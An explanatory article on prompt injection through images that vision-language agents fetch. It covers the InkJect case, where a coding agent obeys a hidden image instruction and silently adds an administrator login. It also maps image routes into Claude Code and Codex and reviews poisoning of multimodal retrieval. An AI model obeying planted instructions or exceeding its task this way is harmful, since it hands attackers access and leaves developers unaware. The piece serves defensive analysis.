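# Prompt injection through images that vision-language models fetch on their own, and how one planted image reaches many users

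## What the attack is and the conditions it needs

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in the model's input that overrides what its developer or user wanted. The attacker can write the instruction into an image and leave it where an AI agent, a model that fetches content and takes actions on its own, will pick it up during ordinary work. The attacker then never needs to contact the person whose session the image affects.

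A recent example is InkJect, which the AI security company DeepKeep (2026) announced on 1 July 2026. In its test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website, using a public repository (a shared store of code and project files) as a reference. One image in the repository contained hidden instructions. The model processed the image as part of the job and added a member login system with administrator credentials, which would give an attacker full access to the site's back end. According to DeepKeep, the developer saw no sign of anything beyond the requested page. The company lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini as susceptible.

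The announcement is a press release from DeepKeep, which sells protection against the problem. DeepKeep writes that success rates varied across the models but doesn't give the rates, the number of attempts, or the software in which the models ran. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, covered the company's longer blog post for the Russian security site SecurityLab and adds that all four models followed the hidden instruction both when the text was nearly invisible and when it was distorted. Antipov also describes a different demonstration, in which the user asks the agent to put a site live from a public repository and the agent also creates an extra administrator account. That account gives no rates either, and IT-Online, a South African trade outlet, repeats the press release without an independent test. Taken at face value, the evidence shows that the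 attack worked at least once on each of four commercial models, but how often it works is unknown.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instruction into the model's input themselves, whereas in indirect prompt injection, they put it in outside content, such as a web page, email or file, that the model processes while working for someone else.

Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in who supplies the instruction, and an image can carry either kind. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collects early cases against the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images. In the simplest, a user uploaded an image whose text told the model to give a greeting instead of a description, and the model gave the greeting. This was direct injection, but it would have been indirect if the user had not known what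 the image contained. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2023) points out that because users can unknowingly upload such images, even a model with no connection to the outside world is vulnerable. InkJect instead relies on autonomous retrieval, in which the agent fetches content during a task without the user choosing or seeing it, so no user has to upload the image.

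Indirect prompt injection and its use through images both date from 2023. In February, Greshake and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on their own test applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can act remotely by placing prompts in data the application is likely to retrieve. In July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated the attack through images on the open models LLaVA and PandaGPT. In October, Riley Goodside posted an image that looked like an empty white square but contained off-white text. When asked what the image said, GPT-4V replied that it did not know and then mentioned a discount at a cosmetics chain, as the hidden text directed. Willison recorded the case the same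 day. Goodside uploaded the image himself, but his post, which DailyAI reproduced, describes it as meant "for use as a web background", so he already had in mind an image that a model would encounter on a web page.

DeepKeep's near-invisible variant uses the same trick more than two and a half years later. The company's press release also claims that the attack vector had received "little more than a single academic paper", but published work contradicts this if the attack vector is read broadly. The paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues was three years old at the time of the announcement. By April 2024, *Unbridled Icarus* (2024) had surveyed the risks of image inputs, citing that paper, others on attacks through text in images, and Johann Rehberger's 2023 account of using a picture for prompt injection against Google's Bard chatbot. In March 2025, *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection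 Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) evaluated injection by visible text on both open and closed models. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference that year, described images that steer the style, sentiment or point of view of a model's answers about them. Three months after InkJect, *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), a paper on extracting stored data through images, called instruction injection by image "an established line of work" and claimed no novelty for it.

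A narrower version of DeepKeep's claim holds up better. Most of these papers measure how an image supplied by the experimenter or a user affects a model's answer. Fewer study images that a coding agent collects itself and that change the code it writes. DeepKeep also has outside support for its complaint that existing defences miss the visual channel. *Walking the Embedding Space* makes the same observation about the classifiers and statistical filters used in practice against prompt injection, which work on text and do not themselves examine an image's pixels.

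### How an image enters the model

A language model processes text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A VLM also has to convert images to vectors, usually in three steps. A processor first resizes the image to dimensions the model accepts. An image encoder then divides it into small square patches and computes a vector, or embedding, for each patch, taking into account the patches around it. Another layer converts these embeddings to the format of the text vectors, and the language model receives both as one sequence.

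NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* uses Google's open model PaliGemma 2 as its worked example. An encoder called SigLIP turns the picture into image tokens, which are joined to the text tokens before the language model, Gemma 2, processes either. The version NVIDIA used resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into patches 14 pixels on a side, so 256 vectors, in 16 rows of 16, represent the whole image. A screenshot 2,240 pixels wide shrinks tenfold, which leaves letters that were 12 pixels high barely more than one pixel high, too small for any encoder to read. Commercial models generally keep far more detail, often by cutting a large image into tiles, and what an attacker can hide in a picture depends on how much detail the model keeps.

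Other designs combine text and images earlier. Meta's Llama 4 is an early-fusion model, and NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes it as aligning text and image embeddings in one shared space. The security consequence is much the same, because once the vectors are in the sequence, the image can influence the output just as the text can. NVIDIA tested this by giving PaliGemma 2 a photograph of a red traffic light and asking whether to stop or go. Small computed changes to the pixels moved the model's answer from "stop" to "go", and a second set of changes produced "eject", an answer the designer of such a system might never have planned for. This shows that controlling the picture alone can be enough to decide the answer. However, the experiment needed full access to the model's weights, so it is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could do this to a commercial product.

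Nothing in the model's input sequence reliably marks who has the authority to give instructions. Developers separate the system prompt, the user's messages and tool results with role markers, and they train models to give these parts different weight. But that weighting is a learned tendency, and no software enforces it. Within an image, no marker separates writing from the rest of the picture. The model receives a sentence on a shop sign, a label in a diagram and an attacker's command as the same kind of patch vectors.

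Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the resulting fault "principal trust inversion". In a typical deployment, the developer's instructions should outrank the operator's, the operator's should outrank the user's, and anything from the environment should come last, but most agents treat material from the environment as highly trusted. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traces every surveyed attack on the tool-using part of agents to this inversion. Only one person did the classifying, so the word "every" deserves some caution, though the mechanism itself is not in much dispute. Willison wrote in 2023 that models are useful because they follow the instructions they receive, and that nobody could then solve the problem of telling good instructions from bad ones.

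### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. The harness turns it into an agent. This is the software around the model that controls what it is shown, which tools it has and which actions need approval. The harness sends the model a sequence containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools. The model may answer with a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and its inputs, for instance "open this file". If the harness allows the call, it carries it out, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

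In the InkJect case, the request for an information page would set off a series of tool calls, some to look through the repository and others to write files. When a call returns an image, the harness has it encoded and adds it to the context alongside the developer's request. Chu notes that tool results typically enter the context without any explicit mark of how far to trust them. Once the image is in the context, the instruction hidden in it can affect every later call, including those that write code.

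The image can also take effect later in a session, because each new run of the model normally processes the earlier sequence again, including the images. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes manipulated images that made models recommend a chosen product or stock after more than 25 unrelated turns, and only when the user raised the relevant topic. These results come from conversations rather than coding tasks, but an agent keeps its history in much the same way unless the harness trims it.

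### Six conditions for harm

A hidden instruction in an image does damage only if six conditions hold. DeepKeep's test meets them as follows, though at each one something fairly ordinary would have stopped the attack.

| Condition | In the InkJect test | What would have stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted:** the attacker gets the image into a place that agents draw on | The image was in a public repository | The repository's maintainers reject the file, or the developer works from another source |
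| **Fetched:** the agent loads the image during the task | The model retrieved and processed it as part of the job | The agent opens only the code files, or the harness passes on text alone |
| **Still readable:** the instruction survives resizing and other processing | The models could read faint or distorted text | Shrinking or compression destroys the lettering |
| **Obeyed:** the model acts on the instruction | The model added the login system | The model treats the text as part of a picture and builds only the information page |
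| **Permitted:** the agent has enough access to carry it out | The agent could write login code as well as page content | The harness confines edits to the new page, or asks before any change to accounts |
| **Not noticed in time:** nobody catches the action before it does harm | The developer had no indication of the addition | Someone reviews the changed files and removes the login system before the site goes live |

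Each condition presupposes the ones above it. For an image already in place, the chance of harm in one session is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(fetched) × P(readable, if fetched) × P(obeyed, if readable) × P(permitted, if obeyed) × P(unnoticed, if carried out)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent opens the image in 20% of sessions, that the text survives in 90% of those, that the model then follows the injected instructions 30% of the time, and that the last two conditions each hold half the time. Multiplying these rates gives a successful attack in about 1.4% of sessions. A researcher who shows the same model a legible image directly would report an attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts) of 30%. That figure measures only how often the model follows the instructions, so using it as the risk for this system would overstate the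 risk about twentyfold. Even a 1.4% rate matters, though, because thousands of sessions may draw on the same repository.

Experiments can also separate the stages. *多模態注入* (Eric, 2026), a tutorial on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, reports 20 runs with synthetic images and checks, in order, whether the information in the picture reached the model, whether the model obeyed, and whether anything crossed a security boundary. Eric predicted beforehand only that the information would reach the model. This order makes sense because a model that could not read an instruction has not been shown to resist it, and a sharper copy of the same image might succeed.

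DeepKeep's test is more informative about some of the six conditions than others. The release does not describe an attacker getting an image past a repository's maintainers, and it does not name the harness, so it is unclear which agents would have opened the image unprompted. It is also unclear how hard the change was to spot. The developer received no indication of it, but that may mean only that the model's closing message left out the login system. A whole login system would be conspicuous in a list of changed files, and DeepKeep does not mention whether anyone looked at one.

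The permissions this attack needs are hard to withhold in this example. An agent that builds web pages has to write code, and an agent that can write an information page can often write a login form too, so the developer's own request had already justified most of the access the attacker needed. In the version that Antipov describes, where the agent puts the site live, a harness could more easily hold back the harmful step, because creating an administrator account is a separate operation that can require a person's approval. If no approval is required, though, there is less time to notice the attack, because the extra account works as soon as the agent has finished, whereas code for an unwanted login system does nothing until someone publishes it.

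## Listing the routes by which images reach the model

Whether an attacker can plant an image and whether the agent will fetch it both depend on the routes by which images get into the model's context, so an assessment of a system starts with a list of these routes. Each route needs answers to four questions:

1. Who can put an image there, or change one that is already there?
2. What triggers the fetch: the user, the agent's own choice, or the harness acting automatically?
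3. Does the user see the image?
4. Does the model receive the pixels, or only text about the image, such as a file name, a caption or alt text (a short description that a page's author attaches for people who can't see the picture)?

The fourth question rules out many routes. If only the file name and alt text reach the model, faint lettering in the picture can't affect it. An attacker can still put an instruction in the alt text, but that is ordinary text injection, which text filters can inspect.

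Building the list from the agent's tools is easier than imagining every place where someone might leave an image. For each tool, the assessor checks whether it can return an image and whether it can return text that leads the agent to one. They need to check the installation they are assessing, because tool sets differ. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the set depends on the provider, the platform and the user's settings.

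### Which agents open images unprompted

Claude Code can open an image that nobody has attached or mentioned. According to Anthropic's tools reference as of October 2026, Claude mostly decides for itself when to use its tools. One of these, Read, opens files and passes image files to the model as pictures. Even in Manual mode, where the user approves many actions one by one, Read needs no approval for files inside the working directory. If the user has copied a repository into that directory, Claude can view any image in it without asking.

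Images reach OpenAI's coding agent Codex by two routes. Users can paste in screenshots and design specifications or name image files on the command line (OpenAI, *Codex CLI features*). The second route is view_image, a tool that an OpenAI developer, dedrisian-oai (2025), added in August 2025 "so Codex can find and see images by itself". The tool is on by default, but an operator can switch it off in the configuration. An inventory that lists only the images users attach would miss this second route.

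These documents show that both agents can open images unprompted, but not how often they do so when no text points to the image. Small details of the harness can affect how often this happens. For example, a model may avoid opening images with a file-reading tool whose description warns that it handles non-text files badly, even if the tool would work. The inventory should therefore list this route as open, with its frequency still to be measured.

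Claude Code's WebFetch tool converts an HTML page to Markdown, a plain-text format, and usually passes the result to a separate model call that extracts what Claude asked for. Claude receives that extract, so it gets at most a description or the address of a picture on the page. To see the picture, Claude would have to download the file with a shell command and then open it with the Read tool.

A browsing agent that works from screenshots receives every picture on the visible part of the page, whether or not any text refers to it. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes the usual design, in which the agent takes a screenshot of the current page together with its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements, and then chooses something to click. An agent that uses only the accessibility tree receives the alt text and no pixels. Since both kinds are sold as browser agents,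 the operator has to find out whether the product sends screenshots to the model.

### Repositories and the files that point to images

In a public code repository, the maintainers control the main version, but almost anyone can propose a change through a pull request. An agent that works from the main version sees images that the maintainers added or accepted. An agent that reviews pull requests opens files before any maintainer has accepted them, so a stranger with a free account can show it an image.

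README files and documentation pages usually link to their images. An agent that reads a README as text receives each image's alt text and its path or URL, and needs a second tool call to see the picture. The surrounding text can make that call very likely, for instance if it includes an instruction to follow the layout shown in a diagram.

Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, can point to images even more effectively. Projects use these files to tell coding agents how to build, test and change their code. According to *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot load them at the start of a session and keep them as persistent context. A reference to an image in such a file therefore reaches the model in every session that loads the file, with the authority of a project rule.

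A reviewer could easily overlook a new line in these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 repositories and found that developers change them often, mostly through small additions. The typical CLAUDE.md has about 485 words and scores 16.6 on a standard readability scale, where anything below 30 counts as very difficult. A line that refers the agent to a mock-up would look like another small addition, and to check it the reviewer would have to open the picture as well as read the line.

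Some people without access to the repository can also write to an instruction file. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the company's red team built a malicious software library and made a small test project depend on it. When Codex built the project, the library's code ran and wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed the file and added a five-minute delay to the program, although the developer had asked only for a different greeting. The new file existed in the agent's working copy but not in the repository's history, so a review of the repository beforehand would not have found it.

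This was a staged demonstration that involved no images. OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to the risk from a compromised library, and NVIDIA called that a fair assessment, since such a library can already run code. The demonstration means that the inventory's answer to "who can write there?" has to include the developers of every dependency that runs code during the build.

### Images that change after review

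A hotlinked image is one that a page or document loads from someone else's server. The page or document contains only the image's address, so each time a browser or agent loads the image, it requests that address and gets whatever file the server sends at that moment.

Suppose a maintainer reviews a README with a hotlinked diagram, opens the image's address and sees a harmless picture. A month later, the server's owner replaces the file. The address stays the same, so the repository's history shows no change, but the next agent to download the diagram gets a different image. The domain may also have changed hands since the review, because it can lapse and someone else can buy it. The server can also send different files to different visitors. Claude Code's WebFetch identifies itself in each request with a label beginning "Claude-User", so a server could send it a different image from the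 one it sends to a person's browser.

A pinned copy is a stored file that the agent loads by a reference to its exact contents. Git, the system behind most code repositories, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) from each file's contents. The identifier of a commit, a saved version of the project, depends on the hashes of all its files, so changing a single pixel in an image changes the identifier. An agent that checks out the reviewed commit therefore gets the same bytes as the reviewer. A branch name such as "main" doesn't guarantee this, because it moves to a new commit whenever the maintainers add one.

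The same choice arises in applications that send images to a model directly. Anthropic's API accepts an image as a web address, or as a file that the developer uploads once and refers to by an identifier. If an application checks an image and then passes on its address, the model may receive a different image from the one the application checked. Uploading the checked image and passing on its identifier avoids this.

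Pinning only guarantees that the image hasn't changed since the review. If the reviewer missed near-invisible text, the pinned copy preserves it faithfully.

### Documents, email and shared libraries

Images can reach the model inside notebooks and PDFs. When Claude Code opens a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, its Read tool returns the charts along with the code. For PDFs of more than ten pages, Claude Code reads ranges of pages and uses a program to render each page as an image. A filter that blocks files ending in .png or .jpg would not catch these images.

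Anyone who knows an address can send it an email, so more people can plant an image through email than through almost any other route. Some harnesses pass the model only the message text, while others open attachments or render the whole message. Images in email are often hotlinked too, so the image scanned on arrival may differ from the one the agent loads later.

More people can usually add or change images in shared design libraries, stock-image collections and image hosts than the team using them expects, including contractors, former staff whose accounts still work, and outside suppliers. A user who attaches a file from one of these sources may not know what it contains. *Working with Images in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the example of handing Codex a design mock-up and asking for matching web code. If the mock-up came from a shared library, someone else may have edited it since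 the user last looked. If the agent searches a stored collection and picks the image itself, the search ranking determines whether a planted image comes up.

Tools can also create images during the task. Willison describes a Claude Code session in which the agent built a page, took a screenshot of it in a browser and opened the screenshot to check a menu. The screenshot would include anything the page loaded from elsewhere. Willison could see what the agent was viewing because Anthropic's desktop app displays the images Claude opens, but in an automated pipeline nobody may be watching. Vaughan suggests attaching browser screenshots to Codex in such pipelines so that it can diagnose visual faults. He also reports that view_image now returns an image address that other tools can use, so one tool may pass an image it opened to the next.

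The inventory should note the image size each route delivers, since small or faint text may stay legible on one route but not another. Claude Code shrinks large images and further compresses any still over 500 kilobytes. Codex also resizes images by default, but in March 2026 *Add under-development original-resolution view_image support* (Hawthorne, 2026) added an optional feature that sends images to newer models at their original resolution. Turning it on would let the model read details that resizing used to destroy.

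### Adverts on trusted pages

Ads let a stranger pay to place content on a trustworthy owner's page. *AdInject* tests whether such ads can misdirect a browsing agent. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the agent nor the user's request, and can supply only the text, image and link that an ad normally contains. They wrote ads that presented a click as a necessary step in the agent's task, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked.

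On 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of mock websites, an agent running GPT-4o clicked the malicious ads in 93.5% of cases when it had both the accessibility tree and a screenshot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 66.7%. Neither agent ever clicked an ordinary coffee ad, so the wording of the malicious ads drew the clicks. GPT-4o still clicked the malicious ads more than 92% of the time when the prompt included general warnings. A warning that named the exact button lowered the rate to 57% when it was placed next to the user's request.

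This is indirect evidence about planted images, because Wang and colleagues varied only the ads' text "due to the complexity of image semantics", though the ads had room for a picture. With the accessibility tree alone, GPT-4o clicked 73.2% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37.9%, well below their rates with the screenshot added. In a setup that labels the clickable elements on the screenshot, GPT-4o clicked in 94% of cases when the ad covered about 8% of the screen, but in only 38% when it covered 4%. Prominence on the screen seems to contribute to the effect, even when the instruction is ordinary text.

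The experiment also didn't test whether an ad network would reject the adverts, because Wang and colleagues used a mock ad server that inserted them directly into the browser. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Wang and colleagues argue that misleading the agent becomes easier once it clicks an advert and lands on a page the attacker controls, but their success rates count only the clicks.

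*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies the corresponding attack through images. The attacker is a merchant or advertiser who controls one product image or ad slot on an otherwise legitimate page. The attacker computes changes to that region so that an agent viewing a screenshot of the page chooses an action the attacker wants. The page's HTML doesn't change, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. Dai and colleagues report that this works against agents built on open models. However, the attacker needs full access to the model's weights, and the method starts from a screenshot of the whole page, which a real advertiser may not be able to predict. Social media posts similarly let strangers place images on a trusted page, and researchers have demonstrated malicious image patches there too.

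### What researchers have found on the open web

In InkJect, *AdInject*, *MIRAGE* and NVIDIA's test, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that other people had planted. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by hand to exclude tutorials and news articles that only quote such phrases.

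Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Targeted searches with two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Most of the injections were crude, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as the headers a server sends with a page.

Relatively few tried to turn an agent against its user. One injection can have several aims, so the counts overlap:

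| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed about 81% of the injections on their own pages. Another 18% were in material that third parties supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and under 2% were in comments and similar user contributions. This suggests that most injections an agent encounters today come from site owners defending themselves against scrapers. The data is weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would have reason to avoid the stock phrases that the search relied on.

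Khodayari and colleagues searched only text and state that their method misses injections in other media. They found some instructions in alt text and list one injection carried by an HTML image element, but they did not examine pixels. Their count is therefore a lower bound on injections in text and does not estimate the number of planted images. They add that their crawl would miss sites that show an injection only to AI agents, and that it may underrepresent social media and pages behind a login.

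When Khodayari and colleagues returned in January 2026 to the injections they had found in visible and hidden page elements, about 34% were gone from the same address. Injections can appear or disappear within three months of a review. The researchers also gave 13 models pages to summarise. The models followed the injected text most often, in 3.9% of runs, when the page had been reduced to plain text. With the HTML intact, the rate was 1.1%, perhaps because the markup shows that a passage was hidden, although some models failed on the longer input before producing an answer. Converting a page to text keeps its images from reaching the model, but it can make an instruction in alt text look like part of the article.

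### A route table for one coding task

A version of the InkJect task could use Claude Code as the harness. A developer would copy a public repository into the working directory at a fixed commit, leave the agent in Manual mode and ask it to build an information page modelled on the project.

| Route | Who can write there | What triggers the fetch | Does the developer see the image? | What the model receives |
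|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image file in the repository | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accepted | Claude opens it with Read, with no approval needed | In the desktop app, yes; otherwise perhaps only the file name | Pixels, possibly shrunk |
| Image on an outside host, linked from the README | Whoever controls the host, at any time | Claude reads the README, then has to download the file | Only by opening the link, which may return a different file | Address and alt text; pixels only after a download |
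| Image named in CLAUDE.md | As for repository files, plus any dependency that runs code during the build | Claude Code loads the instructions, and Claude then opens the image | As for repository files | Text first, then pixels |
| Charts and pages inside notebooks and PDFs | As for repository files | Claude opens the document | Only by opening the same document | Pixels, along with text |
| Reference page on the web | The site's owner, advertisers, people who post there | Claude calls WebFetch, with approval unless the domain already has it | No, the approval concerns the address | Usually a text extract |
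| Screenshot of the finished page | Anyone who controls content that the page loads | Claude runs a browser to check its work | In the desktop app, yes | Pixels |

Images in the repository deserve the most attention because they reach the model as pixels without any approval, and strangers may have contributed them. But they are also the easiest to check, since the commit is fixed and one review covers every later session that uses it.

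An outside image linked from the README can reach the model even though Claude at first receives only its address. If Claude copies the link into the new page and then takes a screenshot to check the layout, the browser downloads the picture and the model receives its pixels. Blocking WebFetch would not prevent this, because the browser makes the request. The inventory for the screenshot route therefore has to include every outside address that the new page loads.

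## Judging whether the system would fetch a planted image

An agent can fetch an image by reference or by search. It fetches by reference when it follows a link in a page or file, such as a README that links to a diagram. It gets that image no matter how many others exist, so the list of routes is mostly enough to judge whether it would fetch a planted one. In a search, the agent or the harness sends a query to a stored collection and gets back the items that match best. A planted image reaches the model only if it outranks nearly everything else in the collection, so a search may never return a picture that an attacker has added to a company's document store.

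The two can also combine, as when a search over a project's documentation returns a text page that refers to an image. In that case, the page has to rank well and the agent has to follow the reference, but the image's content doesn't affect the ranking.

### How a search over images works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering from items that a search over a stored collection has returned. In a multimodal RAG system, those items include images. The system prepares the collection in advance by running every image through an embedding model and storing the resulting vector. When a query arrives, the model computes a vector for the query too. Its training has placed related texts and images close together, so a question about a building's floor plan should get a vector near those of floor plans. The system then scores each image by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ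 between the two vectors:

s(q, d) = cos θ = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the image's. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system sorts the images by score and passes the top k to the VLM with the user's question. The developer chooses k, which is usually small.

Real systems vary this design, which changes what an attacker has to influence. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) also tested a design in which a VLM captions every image in advance and the search compares the query with the captions. The model that answers still receives the image, but the image's rank depends on what the caption mentions. Other systems store text with each image and score both, so anyone who can edit the text can move the image up the ranking. Some add a reranker, a second model that checks a short list of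 results and keeps those it rates most relevant.

### The attacker's two requirements

A planted image has to meet two conditions, called the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025). Let D be the collection of genuine images, p the planted image, R the k images that the search returns from D and p together, and M(q, R) the VLM's output for query q given R.

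1. **Retrieval:** p is in R. Leaving ties aside, this happens exactly when fewer than k images in D score higher than p for the query.
2. **Generation:** M(q, R) is the output the attacker wants, and the model would not have produced it without p.

The overall success rate is the product of two rates:

P(success) = P(p in R) × P(wanted output, if p is in R)

In the chain of six conditions for harm, the retrieval condition corresponds to "fetched", while the generation condition covers both "still readable" and "obeyed". Keeping the two rates separate is useful because an image can do very well on one and fail on the other.

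### A worked example with four images

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show how the ranking works. Each vector is then a point on a circle, described by its angle. Suppose users' queries lie at 0, 40 and 80 degrees and genuine documents at 10, 50 and 90 degrees, so every query has a good match 10 degrees away. The attacker plants an image at 40 degrees. The table shows how the search ranks the four items for each query, with cosine similarities in brackets.

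| Query | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Genuine 10° (0.98) | **Planted 40° (0.77)** | Genuine 50° (0.64) | Genuine 90° (0.00) |
| 40° | **Planted 40° (1.00)** | Genuine 50° (0.98) | Genuine 10° (0.87) | Genuine 90° (0.64) |
| 80° | Genuine 90° (0.98) | Genuine 50° (0.87) | **Planted 40° (0.77)** | Genuine 10° (0.34) |

The search returns the planted image for one of the three queries at k=1, two at k=2, and all three at k=3. By raising k from 1 to 3, the developer has tripled the image's reach without any action by the attacker.

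The planted image scores 0.77 for the queries at both 0 and 80 degrees, but it comes second for the first query and third for the other, because the genuine document at 50 degrees outranks it for the query at 80. An assessor can make this comparison on a real system without planting anything. For each query in the search logs, a planted image has to beat the score of the k-th result. For the query at 0 degrees, that score is 0.98 at k=1 but only 0.64 at k=2, because the collection holds just one good match. If a system always passes on five images and most questions have only one or two relevant ones, a loosely related planted image can take one of the remaining places.

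A larger k also gives the model more genuine images, which can make the generation condition harder to meet. Shereen and colleagues tested this with a small VLM and an older embedding model, CLIP-L. An image designed to work alone produced the attacker's answer word for word when it was the only result, but had no measurable effect when the search passed five images to the model. An image designed for five results recovered part of the effect. In a test by Liang and colleagues, going from one image to three lowered the attacker's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%. Raising k is therefore a poor defense, since it reliably makes the planted image more likely to be retrieved and only sometimes weakens its effect on the answer.

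The example also shows that a narrow subject helps the attacker when many people ask about it but few genuine images cover it, as with a product that came out last week. Queries about one subject lie close together, so a single image can be near all of them. With queries at 36, 40 and 44 degrees and the genuine documents still at 10, 50 and 90, the planted image comes first for every query. But a collection on a narrow subject usually has its genuine documents close together too. If the whole example is shrunk tenfold around 40 degrees, the queries are still at 36, 40 and 44, but the genuine documents move to 37, 41 and 45. Every rank is then the same as in the table, so a narrow subject alone gives the attacker no advantage.

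Medical collections are one crowded case. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that chest X-rays look so alike that many genuine ones lie close to any query. A few planted images are therefore generally not enough to displace them unless the attacker knows the queries. Yang and colleagues instead plant 40 images, less than 1% of the collection, and aim each at the centre of a different cluster.

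### Attackers who know the question

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used by far the largest collections of the studies here, with 481,782 and 335,135 image–text pairs. Each query was a photo and a question about it, and the search returned three pairs. The attacker planted five pairs for each of 50 known queries per collection. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker had no access to the embedding model or the VLM, and each planted pair combined the query's photo and wording with a false description. These pairs took essentially every place in the results. Eight VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average with the larger collection and 94% with the smaller.

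A large collection therefore gives little protection against someone who can predict the query. The top results come only from images near the query, and a copy of the query's own photo is about as near as an image can get.

The number of planted items mattered more. When Liu and colleagues removed duplicate images from the collection, only one of the five planted pairs per query remained. The search apparently still returned it, but alongside two genuine pairs, and the attack's success rate with the larger collection fell from 98% to 54% in their test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 54% figure is the better guide to what a single planted item can do. In all of these tests, Liu and colleagues put the false information in the text because they considered the existing ways of steering a closed VLM through an image too resource-intensive or too weak.

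In *Vis-Poison*, the picture itself contains the false information. The attacker knows the question, starts with a genuine picture that answers it and changes a detail, such as the colour of a pub's drainpipes. The attacker supplies no text and cannot access any model in the target system. Liang and colleagues added each edited picture to a collection of everyday photographs and had the search return only one image. As one of these collections grew from 1,000 to 30,000 photos, the search returned the planted picture for a smaller share of queries. The share fell from 94.6% to 84.1% with the embedding model that suited the attacker best, and from 81.1% to 57.2% with the captioning model that suited the attacker least.

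These results also show the two rates multiplying. When Liang and colleagues showed the edited picture directly to six VLMs, the models gave the attacker's answer about 70% of the time. Multiplying 57.2% by 70% gives 40%, close to the lowest success rate they report for the whole system with 30,000 photos (40.16%). The highest is 65.40%. Even on questions the models could answer correctly without any image, the edited picture led them to give the false answer 62.4% of the time.

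These rates are probably too high for a well-stocked collection. Liang and colleagues describe adding only the edited picture to a set of photographs mostly unrelated to the question. In the worked example, this would mean deleting the genuine document that lies 10 degrees from each query. A real collection would often contain the original picture too, and with k=1 only one of the two can reach the model. The rates also leave out the 27% of cases where the automated editing failed to produce a convincing picture.

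Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, made planted entries compete with genuine ones. They pooled the images for the questions in two benchmarks, MultimodalQA and WebQA, so their collections probably held between a few hundred and a few thousand entries. In their "local attack", the attacker plants one image with a false caption for each known question. An attacker without access to any of the models got the system to give the planted answer for 22% to 46% of the MultimodalQA questions, depending on the VLM and the reranking. Access to the embedding model raised the maximum to 57%.

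On WebQA, an attacker with access to the embedding model got the planted entry into the results for 99.8% of questions, but the VLM gave the false answer for only 23%. Ha and colleagues explain that the VLM received two entries for each WebQA question, so a genuine entry could still lead it to the correct answer.

An attacker may not need to supply an image. In *Hidden in the Metadata* (March 2026), Edemacu and Shokri used the same two benchmarks, left every picture unchanged, and added one false caption for each known question. They say the attacker knows neither the embedding model nor the VLM. On MultimodalQA, three of the four embedding models returned the false caption for 38% to 44% of questions, and 37% to 53% of the final answers counted as successful attacks.

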